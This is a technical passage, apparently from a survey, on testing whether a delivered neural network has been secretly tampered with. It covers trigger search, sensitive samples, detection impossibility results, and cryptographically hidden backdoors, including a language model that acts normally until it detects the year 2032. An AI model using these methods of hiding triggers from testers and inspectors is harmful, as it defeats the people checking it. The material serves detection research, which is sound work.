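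The width of the layer matters for triggers of this kind because it determines how much room there is outside the data. In their work on marking image classifiers, Sutton and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance that a neuron with a randomly drawn direction responds to a random natural image. The bound depends on the total variance of the feature vectors, the length of their mean and the layer's width. For feature vectors centred on zero with an average squared length of 1, and a neuron with a threshold of 0.95, the bound is 0.86% at a width of 128 and 0.027% at a width of 4,096. It falls only in inverse proportion to the width because it rests on so few assumptions about the data. Sutton and colleagues note that feature vectors usually vary mostly in a few directions, which keeps the total variance small and the bound low.

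### Triggers that the tests never contain

Suppose a hidden change acts only on pictures that show a particular printed sticker, and the buyer's staff take pictures only in places without one. The trigger probability p is then zero for the test distribution, so the probability that all m tests miss the change, (1 − p)ᵐ, is 1 for every m. The intrinsic dimension makes no difference, because it describes only the inputs from which the tests are drawn.

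Owners who lock their models rely on the same fact. Sutton and colleagues (2025) also describe a lock that makes an image model perform badly until a small computed patch appears in one corner of the picture. The lock would be useless if ordinary photographs sometimes contained the patch. Someone trying to unlock the model with random photographs would face the same problem as a buyer who looks for a sticker trigger with clean pictures.

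For a language model, the missing element can be an odd combination of ordinary text. In their 2024 experiments, Sutton and colleagues used two kinds of trigger: a factual prompt with random typing errors, and a prompt that follows an unrelated sentence. Other misspellings of the same prompt rarely activated the change. A tester who guessed the right question would therefore probably still miss the trigger, and a test set of cleanly written questions might contain no prompts of the right kind.

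Smaller differences between test inputs and later inputs weaken a test result but don't make it worthless. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three puts p below 0.0003 for pictures like those in the test set. If no kind of picture is more than 100 times as common in use as it was in testing, the trigger probability in use is below 100 × 0.0003, or 3%. Night-time pictures would reach that factor of 100 if they made up 0.1% of the test set and 10% of the pictures in use. The sticker has no such factor because it never appeared in the test set, so the clean result doesn't limit how often the change will act once somebody starts printing stickers.

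## Choosing test inputs instead of drawing them at random

Random test pictures will never expose the sticker trigger if none of them shows the sticker, but the buyer could print stickers and photograph them. A buyer who makes or selects inputs isn't limited by how often a trigger appears in ordinary pictures, and can use the classifier's output on each input to choose the next one. How many tests this saves depends on whether an input outside the trigger region still provides information about where the region is.

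### Searching a list of candidates

Suppose the buyer knows that exactly one of 1,000 stickers triggers the change. If they pick stickers at random and allow repeats, p is 1/1,000 and a 95% chance of detection takes 2,995 tests, as before. If they work through the list without repeats, the same chance takes 950 tests. Certainty takes 999, because if 999 stickers don't trigger the change, the last one must. In general, identifying the trigger among H candidates takes H − 1 tests in the worst case when each test shows only a hit or a miss. A buyer who isn't sure that there is a trigger needs one more test, since the last sticker may also be harmless.

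Working through a list therefore saves about two-thirds of the tests. To save more, the buyer needs each miss to rule out more than one candidate. If every test showed which half of the remaining stickers contained the trigger, ten tests would be enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The number of tests would then grow with the logarithm of H.

A classifier can give such answers if stickers that resemble the trigger also disturb it. For example, the right sticker might turn "ship" into "frog", while a sticker of the right colour but the wrong shape might turn it into "truck". The buyer could then find the right colour first and then the right shape. But if the tampering is a ReLU neuron added to a late layer, the model's answers outside the trigger region are exactly those of the reference model, so a test that misses the region doesn't show how close it came.

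### Two families of tampered classifiers

Two statistics, how well each candidate trigger works and how often each label comes back, do not determine the length of the search. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows this with two families of tampered classifiers, FAST and SLOW, that match on both statistics but require very different numbers of queries.

Each family contains H possible models and H candidate triggers, and each model has exactly one trigger that works. The tester has one of the models and doesn't know which, but has a table of the label every model returns for every candidate. In each query, the tester applies a candidate to a fixed picture and reads the label. At the end, they must name the working trigger.

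With H = 24, each family has 16 core models and eight auxiliary ones. The auxiliary models are easy to identify in both families, so the difference comes from the core models. Eight of the 24 candidates never trigger a core model, but they make it return label 1 or label 2.

In FAST, the label for each candidate gives a different binary digit of the core model's number. Each query halves the possibilities, so four queries identify one model out of 16.

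In SLOW, each of the eight candidates returns label 1 for one of the first eight core models and seven of the second eight, and label 2 for the rest. The split is again eight and eight, so the first answer is as informative as in FAST. But the second answer can leave six models, and each later query may rule out only one. Narrowing these six to one can therefore take five more queries, for a total of seven.

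| Possible models H | FAST | SLOW | Either family, hit or miss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

These are the fewest queries that guarantee success: log₂(2H/3) for FAST, H/3 − 1 for SLOW, and H − 1 when the tester learns only whether the target label came back (hit-or-miss answers). The gap remains even if the tester tolerates some failures. With H = 48, succeeding half the time still takes at least seven queries in SLOW and 23 with hit-or-miss answers. The gap also remains when the tester doesn't have to identify the exact model. Hwang and Seok built a version in which every model has two working triggers and neighbouring models share one. For H = 24, it needs three queries in FAST, four in SLOW and 11 with hit-or-miss answers.

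To check that real networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained 168 classifiers, a FAST and a SLOW version of every model for H = 12, 24 and 48. All used ResNet-18, a common design for images, and were trained on CIFAR-10. The candidate triggers were small patterns in a corner of the picture. All 6,048 labels on the fixed picture matched the tables. Each intended trigger worked on at least 99.97% of 9,000 test pictures, and no other candidate reached 90%. The query counts for these three sizes therefore hold exactly for the trained networks. Accuracy on clean pictures was at least 94.52%, compared with 95.09% before the changes.

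The result applies only when the family of candidates is finite and known and the tester has the whole table of answers in advance. A buyer has neither a list that is sure to include the trigger nor a table of how the classifier would respond to near misses under each possible change. Hwang and Seok also trained the informative wrong labels into the networks on purpose, so the experiment shows that such labels can exist but not that real tampering produces them. A tamperer who wants to stay hidden would prefer the last column of the table.

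### Inputs that react to changed weights

A buyer with a reference model can look for signs that the weights have changed without looking for the trigger. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) developed this idea in *VerIDeep* for customers who upload a model to a cloud service and can then only send it pictures and read its answers. Before uploading, the customer uses their own copy to prepare a few "sensitive samples" and records the right answers.

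Let f(W, x) be the model's scores on picture x with weights W. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the scores change by roughly the derivative of f with respect to W, multiplied by Δw. The customer can't know Δw in advance, so they look for a picture on which all these derivatives are large. The quantity to maximise is

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

the sum of the squared derivatives of every score with respect to every weight considered. He and colleagues considered the weights of the last layer. They started from an ordinary picture and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise S, stopping before it looked much different.

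One picture may not be enough to detect tampering. A weight multiplies the output of the neuron that feeds it, so changing the weight has no effect when that output is zero. He and colleagues therefore prepared 100 sensitive samples and chose a few that together activated as many neurons as possible. In a face-recognition network, ten samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

Very few samples were needed in their experiments, even when the cloud service returned only the top label:

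- For a face-recognition network changed to obey a visual trigger, two samples detected the change 99.8% of the time.
- For a traffic-sign network retrained to misread stop signs, two samples detected it over 99.9% of the time, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary pictures.
- For a CIFAR-10 network compressed from 32-bit to 8-bit weights, five samples detected it 99.1% of the time and ten 99.96%.

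But these changes were broad. Two ordinary pictures detected the retrained traffic-sign network 10.6% of the time, which implies that it disagreed with the original on about 5% of ordinary pictures. By the sampling law, 54 random pictures would have detected it with 95% probability. Using two chosen samples instead of 54 random ones helps when queries cost money, but this result is weak evidence of how well chosen samples would detect a change with p = 0.000001.

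More recent methods choose inputs for which the classifier's top scores are nearly tied. If an ordinary picture scores 7.1 for "truck" and 6.8 for "car", a change that moves every score by about 0.01 doesn't change the label. If the two scores differ by only 0.0001, the same change flips the label about half the time. With ten classes nearly tied and each score moving independently, the label changes about nine times in ten. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) places inputs in pairs on both sides of a boundary between classes, because nobody can predict which way a boundary will move.

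*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods, including sensitive samples. Two of them, IBSF (2024) and SDBF (2025), search for pictures on which several classes tie. SDBF also raises the tied scores to make the model's answer less stable. In MiSentry (2024), the tester makes modified copies of the model and adjusts pictures until the copies disagree with the original. Hoque and colleagues made 270 altered models from three network designs and three image collections, and recorded how often the top label changed.

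| Change to the model | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | MiSentry | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 0.24% | 0.01% | 0.50% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| One chosen picture redirected | 0.86% | 18.9% | 4.5% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| Patch backdoor, whole model retrained | 6.4% | 30.6% | 38.7% | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| Up to five bits flipped | 2.3% | 0.03% | 10.0% | 47.2% | 48.0% |
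| Weights rounded to 4–8 bits | 21.1% | 18.8% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| Smallest weights removed | 11.6% | 9.7% | 28.1% | 61.4% | 62.0% |

The sensitive samples did worse than ordinary images on four of the six changes, likely because they are chosen for how much their scores move, regardless of how far the top label leads. If "truck" leads by a wide margin, the scores can move without changing the top label, which was all that Hoque and colleagues recorded. A tester who sees the scores would do better with the same images.

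The second row comes closest to targeted tampering, because the aim was to change the answer on a single picture and keep the others. At the average rates in the table, a tester would need 347 ordinary images or 15 SDBF inputs to detect such a change with 95% probability. Despite this aim, the changes adjusted weights that the model uses on every picture and altered almost one in a hundred answers on ordinary images.

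None of the six changes added a neuron, and the result would probably be different for one that did. A ReLU neuron that is silent on an input leaves every score unchanged, so even exactly tied scores stay tied. Sensitivity is computed from the reference model, which doesn't contain the neuron, so it can't help the tester find where the neuron acts. The 2020 theorem therefore applies to the sensitive inputs as it does to any other fixed list. With 20 usable dimensions and γ = 0.9, ten sensitive inputs have at most a 0.008% chance of revealing a randomly placed trigger.

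Sensitive inputs are more likely to reveal tampering if the tamperer replaces a neuron instead of adding one. If two classes are nearly tied on an input that activated the old neuron, losing even that neuron's small contribution can change the label. But a tamperer will choose a neuron that has little effect on the output, and a sample set that leaves a fifth of the neurons inactive, as in the face-recognition example, may not include an input that activated it.

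Near-ties also make false alarms more likely. He et al. reported no false alarms, because the same network gives the same output for the same input. But these methods deliberately produce borderline pictures, whose labels can change because of rounding differences between machines. The buyer can guard against this by running the reference model on each input on several machines and discarding any input whose label varies. A dishonest host is harder to guard against, since Hoque et al. found that it can often recognise such inputs and pass them to a saved copy of the original model.

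### Reconstructing a trigger

A buyer can look for the trigger itself by trying candidate patterns on ordinary pictures. The trigger probability p is then replaced by ρ, the share of candidate patterns that work. For the sticker, p was zero in the buyer's test set, but ρ is positive as long as the candidates include the sticker or something close enough to it.

Hwang and Seok give a sufficient number of queries for finding a working pattern by random trial without a reference model. Suppose one pattern in 1,000 works, working patterns succeed on at least 90% of pictures, and the others succeed on at most 10%. To find a working pattern with 95% probability, it is enough to try 3,689 patterns on 40 pictures each, which takes about 148,000 queries. With a reference model, the buyer needs only one disagreement, so about 3,330 queries are enough if each uses a new pattern and a new picture. In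 practice, far fewer than one pattern in 1,000 may work. A four-by-four patch of black and white pixels already has 65,536 versions, before the buyer varies its position or uses colour.

Optimisation can greatly shorten this search if a partly correct pattern has a partial effect. The buyer picks a possible target class, say "truck", and takes a small set of clean pictures from other classes. They add an arbitrary pattern to all the pictures and calculate how each of its pixels should change to raise the "truck" score. After many small changes, they have a pattern that makes the classifier label most of the pictures as trucks. They keep the pattern as small as possible, because a large enough one would work on any classifier.

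The buyer repeats this for every class and compares the results. In a clean classifier, each class needs a fairly large pattern. If someone has built in a small trigger for "truck", the smallest pattern for "truck" will be much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, measures how much of the picture each pattern covers and reports any class whose pattern is unusually small. It doesn't need a reference model or the training data, but the buyer needs the model's weights to calculate the pixel changes directly.

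Comparing classes doesn't work when there are only two, as in a test for one disease. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) compare pictures within a class instead. For each picture, they find approximately the smallest change that flips its label, then add the same change to other pictures of that class. They call the average share that also flip the expected transferability (ET).

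Take two random pictures of the same class. Let M be the probability that each one's change flips the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, with probability 1 − M − N, exactly one change transfers, and a randomly chosen direction then succeeds half the time. So

ET = M + ½(1 − M − N) = ½ + ½(M − N).

ET therefore exceeds one half exactly when mutual transfer (M) is more common than no transfer (N). In a clean classifier, the smallest change for one picture usually fails on another. If M were 5% and N were 70%, ET would be 0.175. In a classifier with a backdoor, the hidden pattern is a small change that works on nearly every picture, so many of the separate searches find something like it. If M were 80% and N were 10%, ET would be 0.85. The threshold of one half doesn't need adjusting for picture size or kind of data. However, the claim that N exceeds one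 half in clean classifiers rests on experience rather than proof.

A small clean set is enough, assuming a single small pattern flips many different inputs. The buyer can then find the trigger starting from any clean picture, and ten pictures that lead to the same pattern are strong evidence of tampering. It doesn't matter how rarely the pattern occurs in ordinary data. Choosing inputs has its largest advantage over random drawing here, because random drawing takes about 1/p tests and p can be zero.

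The change in the theorems breaks that assumption if it acts only on one feature vector and its close neighbours. There may be no common pattern that moves pictures of ships, frogs and dogs into such a small region. The smallest change that flips each picture is then an ordinary adversarial example that the reference model would also have, so ET stays low. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero outside the trigger region causes a further problem for optimisation. Small changes to a picture outside that region leave the neuron's output at zero, so the calculated pixel changes are the same as for the reference model and don't point towards the trigger.

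An experiment by Hwang and Seok suggests how much the search depends on near misses. Their search kept the most successful patterns so far and altered them one pixel at a time. With 32,768 queries, it usually found a working trigger in classifiers with an ordinary backdoor. They had also trained two other kinds of classifier to respond less to near misses, and the search succeeded in about 8% of trials with one kind and in none with the other. Knowing which wrong labels came back, instead of only hit or miss, made no consistent difference, although in FAST those labels saved nearly all the queries. If a tamperer has hidden the change with cryptography, there may be no practical search that can find a trigger.

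### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Researchers who study language models face a related problem when they estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models and single output tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, random sampling would have a 48% chance of producing the most common of these outputs at least once and a 0.007% chance of producing the rarest.

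One solution is importance sampling. The tester searches for inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, samples from them, and weights each hit to correct for how unlikely the input was in the original distribution. If the search raises the rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, 29 tests have a 95% chance of including a hit. Wu and Hilton found this more accurate overall than their second approach, which extrapolates from the model's internal activations.

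Importance sampling still depends on finding a triggering input. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difficulty with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody has a feasible way to find an input with a chosen hash, but because the outputs behave like random numbers, it is easy to estimate that about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ inputs has it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, searches over inputs often find nothing and return an estimate of zero.

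Activation methods don't require a search over inputs. In Wu and Hilton's version, the tester splits each recorded activation vector into a part that makes the target output more likely and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 recorded vectors, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the target output even though no recorded input did. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but they are not. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

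A newer method divides the rare event into levels. To estimate a probability of 1 in a billion, the tester can find the score that one activation vector in ten exceeds, generate new vectors above that score, find the score that one in ten of those exceeds, and so on. Nine steps reach 1 in a billion, and each needs only enough vectors to measure a probability of about 1 in 10. The new vectors come from a distribution fitted to real activations, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the fit is. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the older one on models with one and four layers and about as well on a model with two. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could be the better choice because it tended to overestimate.

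In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to the much larger number of prompts a model receives in use. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. They measure each test prompt's probability q of getting a harmful answer and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. They found that −ln q for the riskiest prompt falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts. For example, suppose −ln q is 10 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 5 for the riskiest in 1,000, so q rises from 0.005% to 0.7%. If −ln q halves again with each further factor of ten, it will be 1.25 for the riskiest prompt in 100,000, and that prompt will get a harmful answer 29% of the time.

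In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest values, so a few unusual prompts can distort the forecast. In tests that used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues also examine rare answers that arise from randomness in a model's output, which they say current safety evaluations disregard.

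All these methods rely on small effects that appear before the large one, which a hidden change without partial effects does not produce. In the buyer's classifier, a picture either triggers the change or doesn't, so the probability that Jones and colleagues would measure is zero for every test picture outside the trigger region, and there is no rising series to extend. In a language model with a silent added neuron, each test prompt may have some chance of a bad answer, but that chance is the same as in the reference model, so the forecast is the same for both models.

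The activation methods do no better if they use only the last layer. As long as the added neuron is inactive on every sampled input, the tampered model and the reference model produce identical activations after it, so any calculation based on those activations gives the same result for both. The tester may accurately estimate how often the original model would have produced the output but learn nothing about the trigger.

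A tester with the weights can also measure the neuron's weighted sum, which varies from picture to picture even when the output does not. Suppose the threshold corresponds to an alignment of 0.95 and the highest alignment among 10,000 pictures is 0.6. The neuron's output is zero on all of them, but the sums still show which pictures come closest to the threshold. The tester could set levels at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, as in Parulekar and Liu's method, and estimate how rarely the neuron would activate. They could also find the trigger region by adjusting pictures to raise the sum.

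This fits the Alignment Research Center's argument, in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, for estimating how likely rare failures are without first finding an input that causes one. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) expects more from methods that examine a model's internals than from tests of its answers. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts from earlier years would not trigger the change in behaviour, but the mechanism that recognises the date must be somewhere in the weights.

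The sums do not show whether a neuron is harmful, because untampered networks can also contain neurons that never become active on test inputs. A low estimated probability of activation does not show that the neuron is harmless either, because the estimate applies to pictures like the buyer's own, and a person with the sticker can activate the neuron every time.

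## Judging a model without a clean original

A buyer who has a reference model only has to check whether the delivered classifier ever disagrees with it. Without one, the buyer has to judge whether honest training could have produced the delivered classifier. Honest training can produce many different classifiers that disagree with one another on some pictures, so a disagreement with one of them does not prove tampering.

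False alarms now matter as much as misses, because a detector that flags every model misses nothing. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) found in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers had tested almost all published defences only on tampered models and had not reported how often the defences flag clean ones. A small change in honest training can cause a false alarm. The weight scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* wrongly flagged two clean models, which differed from the others in being trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

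### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. A supplier collects N training examples. With probability one half, an attacker replaces a fixed fraction of them with backdoored examples, which come from a different distribution. A standard algorithm then trains the model, and a detector must decide whether the attacker interfered. The detector's error, α, is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so guessing at random gives α = 0.5.

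They compare four types of detector:

| Detector | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | the trained model and m clean test examples |
| Type 1 | the training data and m clean test examples |
| Type 2 | the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples |
| Type 3 | the training data and the exact distributions of clean and backdoored examples |

The buyer has the same access as a Type 0 detector. Each later type can do at least as well as the one before it, because anyone with the training data can train the model, and anyone who knows the clean distribution can draw as many clean examples as they like. So if a Type 2 detector cannot succeed, the buyer cannot either, though a method that works for a Type 2 detector may not work for the buyer.

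The distributions of backdoored and clean examples have to be almost separate, because detection would be hopeless if the two kinds could look exactly alike. The parameter β limits how much the distributions overlap. At β = 0.001, some set of examples contains at least 99.9% of the backdoored ones and at most 0.1% of the clean ones. A Type 3 detector has access to this set. If the attacker replaced a tenth of the training data, the detector could check just 50 training examples for members of the set and keep α below 3%.

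A Type 2 detector doesn't know the set. To guarantee an error of at most α for every pair of distributions that meets the condition, it needs roughly

N ≥ √(β |X| ln(1/(2α)))

training examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For pictures, |X| grows exponentially with the number of pixels, since each added colour value multiplies it by 256. The table gives the bound for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

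| Data | Possible inputs | Fewest training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (a small table of flower measurements) | 2.2 million | 59 |
| Adult (a table of census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.4 billion |
| MNIST digits in pure black and white | 10²³⁶ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| MNIST digits in 256 greys | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose every possible input is equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random list of β|X| inputs and draws all the backdoored examples from it. Because the list is random, a single backdoored example looks like a clean one. The detector can notice the tampering only when the same input appears twice. For a list of length L, repeats become likely after about √L draws, which is why 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

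### Training examples, not test inputs

The figure of 10³⁶⁹⁷ is a value of N, the number of examples on which the supplier trained the model. The bound does not include m, the number of clean test inputs. A Type 2 detector already knows the clean distribution exactly, which is more information than any number of test pictures could provide, so the buyer cannot get around the bound by testing more pictures. The buyer also cannot increase N, because the supplier has already trained the model. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the guaranteed error is practically the same as for a coin toss.

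The bound applies to poisoned training data, while targeted tampering happens after training. The bound still matters to a buyer who distrusts the supplier, because a supplier who can edit the weights could have poisoned the data instead. But methods that find poisoned data can't detect a change made to the weights after clean training, because it leaves no trace in the training data.

### How much the premises matter

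The theorem is about a single detector that has to work for every clean distribution and every attacker. For any such detector, some distribution and attacker together defeat it, but the proof does not give one attacker who defeats all detectors. The clean data in the proof are noise, with every possible picture equally likely. A buyer who deals only with photographs could use a detector that would fail on noise.

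Limiting the inputs to plausible pictures would lower the bound but not make it practical. If only 10¹⁰⁰ pictures were plausible, all equally likely, the same proof would still require about 4 × 10⁴⁸ training examples. Knowing something about the attacker helps much more.

The attacker in the proof may also be harmless. The definition only requires the training data to come from a different distribution, and training on a random list of inputs might not change the model in a way an attacker would want. Pichler and colleagues therefore add a small example in which the attack does damage. The data are two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class, and the detector checks whether the points have the expected distribution when projected onto a certain line. An attacker who knows the line moves about half of the 150 training points without changing this distribution, and swaps their labels.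 This shifts the classifier's boundary, but clean data would produce the detector's result about 24% of the time, so the detector raises no alarm.

Detection is possible if clean and backdoored examples never overlap, because β is then zero and the bound disappears. In that case, a single training example that could not have come from clean data proves that someone interfered. If clean pictures never showed the printed sticker, a training picture with the sticker would be such proof, but the buyer would need the training data to find it.

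Detection is also possible when there are very few possible inputs. The detector counts how often each one occurs in the training data and compares the counts with the clean distribution. Pictures with four black-and-white pixels have 16 possible versions, and about 74,000 training examples are enough for α = 0.1 if the attacker replaced a tenth of the examples. For Iris, the same theorem requires about 4 × 10¹⁵ examples, while the lower bound is 59. For sample sizes between those two numbers, the theory doesn't show whether detection is possible.

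Clean test inputs can help if the tester can rule out enough distributions in advance. Pichler and colleagues prove that if a tester can learn from clean examples to recognise data from a different distribution, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples does almost as well as a Type 3 detector. They conclude that detectors have to be "adversary-aware", meaning they rely on assumptions about the data or the attack.

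Attempts to camouflage the trigger, for example, did not change the weight scan's scores, because the highest scores came from layers 6 to 8, which the camouflage did not alter. An attacker who knew this could try to disguise those layers too. The scan also separated tampered models from clean ones less clearly on models other than SmolLM2, which its developer had used to design it. Tampered versions of SmolLM2 scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold, compared with 1.34 to 4.52 times for Qwen.

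### Changes hidden by cryptography

The detectors in these theorems have unlimited computing time, but real testers don't, so a tamperer can also hide a change behind a problem that nobody knows how to solve fast enough. In this literature, a tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A tester's advantage is how often it flags tampered models minus how often it flags clean ones. The advantage is 1 for a perfect tester and 0 for one that guesses.

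*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the threat with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's held-out tests, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few bits of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and can sell this service to applicants.

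Their first result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The changed classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It behaves differently from the original only when the signature is valid, so finding a trigger without the secret key requires forging a signature.

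This defeats even a tester who can query the original model alongside the changed one, which the buyer can't do. No efficient tester can find an input on which the two models differ, whether it chooses inputs cleverly or at random. If a random input had a valid signature with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, for example, finding one with 95% probability would take about 10³⁹ random tests. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography rests on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

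Someone who reads the weights may still notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because this construction is not designed to hide it. That would be good reason to reject the model, even if the reader could not produce a trigger. Comparing the file's hash with the original's would also reveal the change.

In the second result, the dishonest trainer can hide the change even from someone who reads the weights, but only in networks with one hidden layer whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and never adjusts. The trainer uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a faint pattern along a secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these numbers from genuine random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed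 to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on the hardness of a different problem, sparse PCA.

The secret is easier to copy than a signature key. Anyone who sees one ordinary input and its triggered version can subtract them to get the secret, and then use it to trigger the change on any other input. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness in the lattice version. An efficient attacker without the secret can find even stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

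Bogdanov and colleagues hide a change even from testers with unlimited computing time. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random layer with fewer outputs than inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, no tester's advantage can exceed the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. If the first layer reduced 3,072 pixel values to 128, this limit would be about 0.2. A limit of 0.01 would require 10,000 inputs for every output.

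This change lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one that gets almost the same output. Clean networks of this type also have such pairs, so a tester with unlimited computing power could find one by exhaustive search without proving tampering. No efficient algorithm can find a pair in a clean network, assuming that standard lattice problems are hard.

White-box results apply to testers who can read the weights. Extending these results to networks in general has required stronger tools. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this approach is far from practical and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs.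 A buyer expecting an ordinary trained network would find such a model strange with or without a backdoor.

### Hidden directions in trained networks

Proofs are harder for ordinary trained networks because nobody has a formula for the distribution of honestly trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a method for modern networks and gives a proof for an idealised setting. Its claim that no efficient tester can detect the change in trained networks remains a conjecture.

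Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by constructing their own clean distribution. They make the clean comparison model by adding random noise to some of the weights in a clean classifier's fully connected layers, which turn features into a decision. The tampered model has the same kind of noise plus a small component along a hidden direction. The method works for convolutional networks and for vision transformers, a newer design for image classifiers.

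To tell the two apart, a tester has to solve the sparse PCA problem. The tester gets a number of vectors of length 512, say, and has to decide whether they are pure noise or vary slightly more along one unknown direction. The direction is sparse, meaning it involves only a few of the 512 positions. If it involves 22, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of positions. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do much better than guess when the direction is sparse enough and the extra variation small enough. They base this on the planted clique conjecture, which states that no efficient algorithm can detect a hidden group of points, all connected to one another, in a random network of n points if the group has fewer than about √n members.

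The theorem guarantees that every efficient tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but it gives no rate, so it doesn't limit the advantage for a network of a particular size. The signature construction has a stronger guarantee, that the advantage shrinks faster than any inverse power of the problem's size.

It is harder to say whether the noisy clean model is the right comparison. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass it, because it gives the same answers as the clean original on nearly every input and contains no trigger. By this standard, a detector that reacts to the noise itself is unsound. But if honest suppliers don't add such noise, a buyer could use a detector that flags every noisy model and catch this attack with few false alarms. The theorem does not rule out such a detector, although the detector would stop being useful if honest suppliers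 began adding noise.

The researchers tested three published detectors on three network designs and three image collections, with ten tampered and ten noisy clean models for each of the nine combinations. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none.

An average of 0.12 is even weaker evidence of detection than it seems. The advantage is an absolute difference, so it can't be negative, and with ten models of each kind chance alone makes it positive. A detector that flagged every model with probability 0.3, tampered or not, would have an average advantage of about 0.16. UNICORN reached 0.50 twice. In one case it flagged five of the ten tampered models and none of the clean ones, which would happen about 1.6% of the time if the two kinds were equally likely to be flagged. With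 27 comparisons, one or two results like this are not surprising.

The tampered models were also less accurate than the clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues give the loss as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 points for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 to 9.1 for a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographed digits. On SVHN, accuracy averaged 94.3% for the noisy clean models and 85.2% for the tampered ones. A tester could tell these two accuracies apart with about 110 labelled pictures and 5% errors in each direction, which is better than any of the three detectors did. This check only works if the tester knows what accuracy to expect, and a dishonest supplier can prevent that by advertising an accuracy of 85%.

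A tester who has the original's outputs doesn't need labels. When accuracy falls by 1.5 points, at least 1.5% of the answers have changed, so about 200 inputs are enough to reveal a difference with 95% probability. The largest drop takes at most 32 inputs, and the smallest about 1,500. Comparing answers can therefore easily expose a hidden direction that no efficient algorithm can find in the weights, if a clean original exists.

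Comparing outputs is an integrity check, so it can show that a model has changed but not that the change is harmful. The noisy clean model agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs, depending on the network and the data. The same test would flag it too, after about 105 inputs at the lowest agreement and 10,000 at the highest. Choudhary and colleagues favour research on neutralising hidden changes without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that this is possible only for some data distributions.

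### When limited model classes make detection possible

These impossibility results depend on how much freedom the tamperer has. Restricting the possible models can make detection feasible, as it did for the finite families of classifiers in the previous section. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies which restrictions are enough when the defender has to judge a single input as it arrives, rather than the model as a whole.

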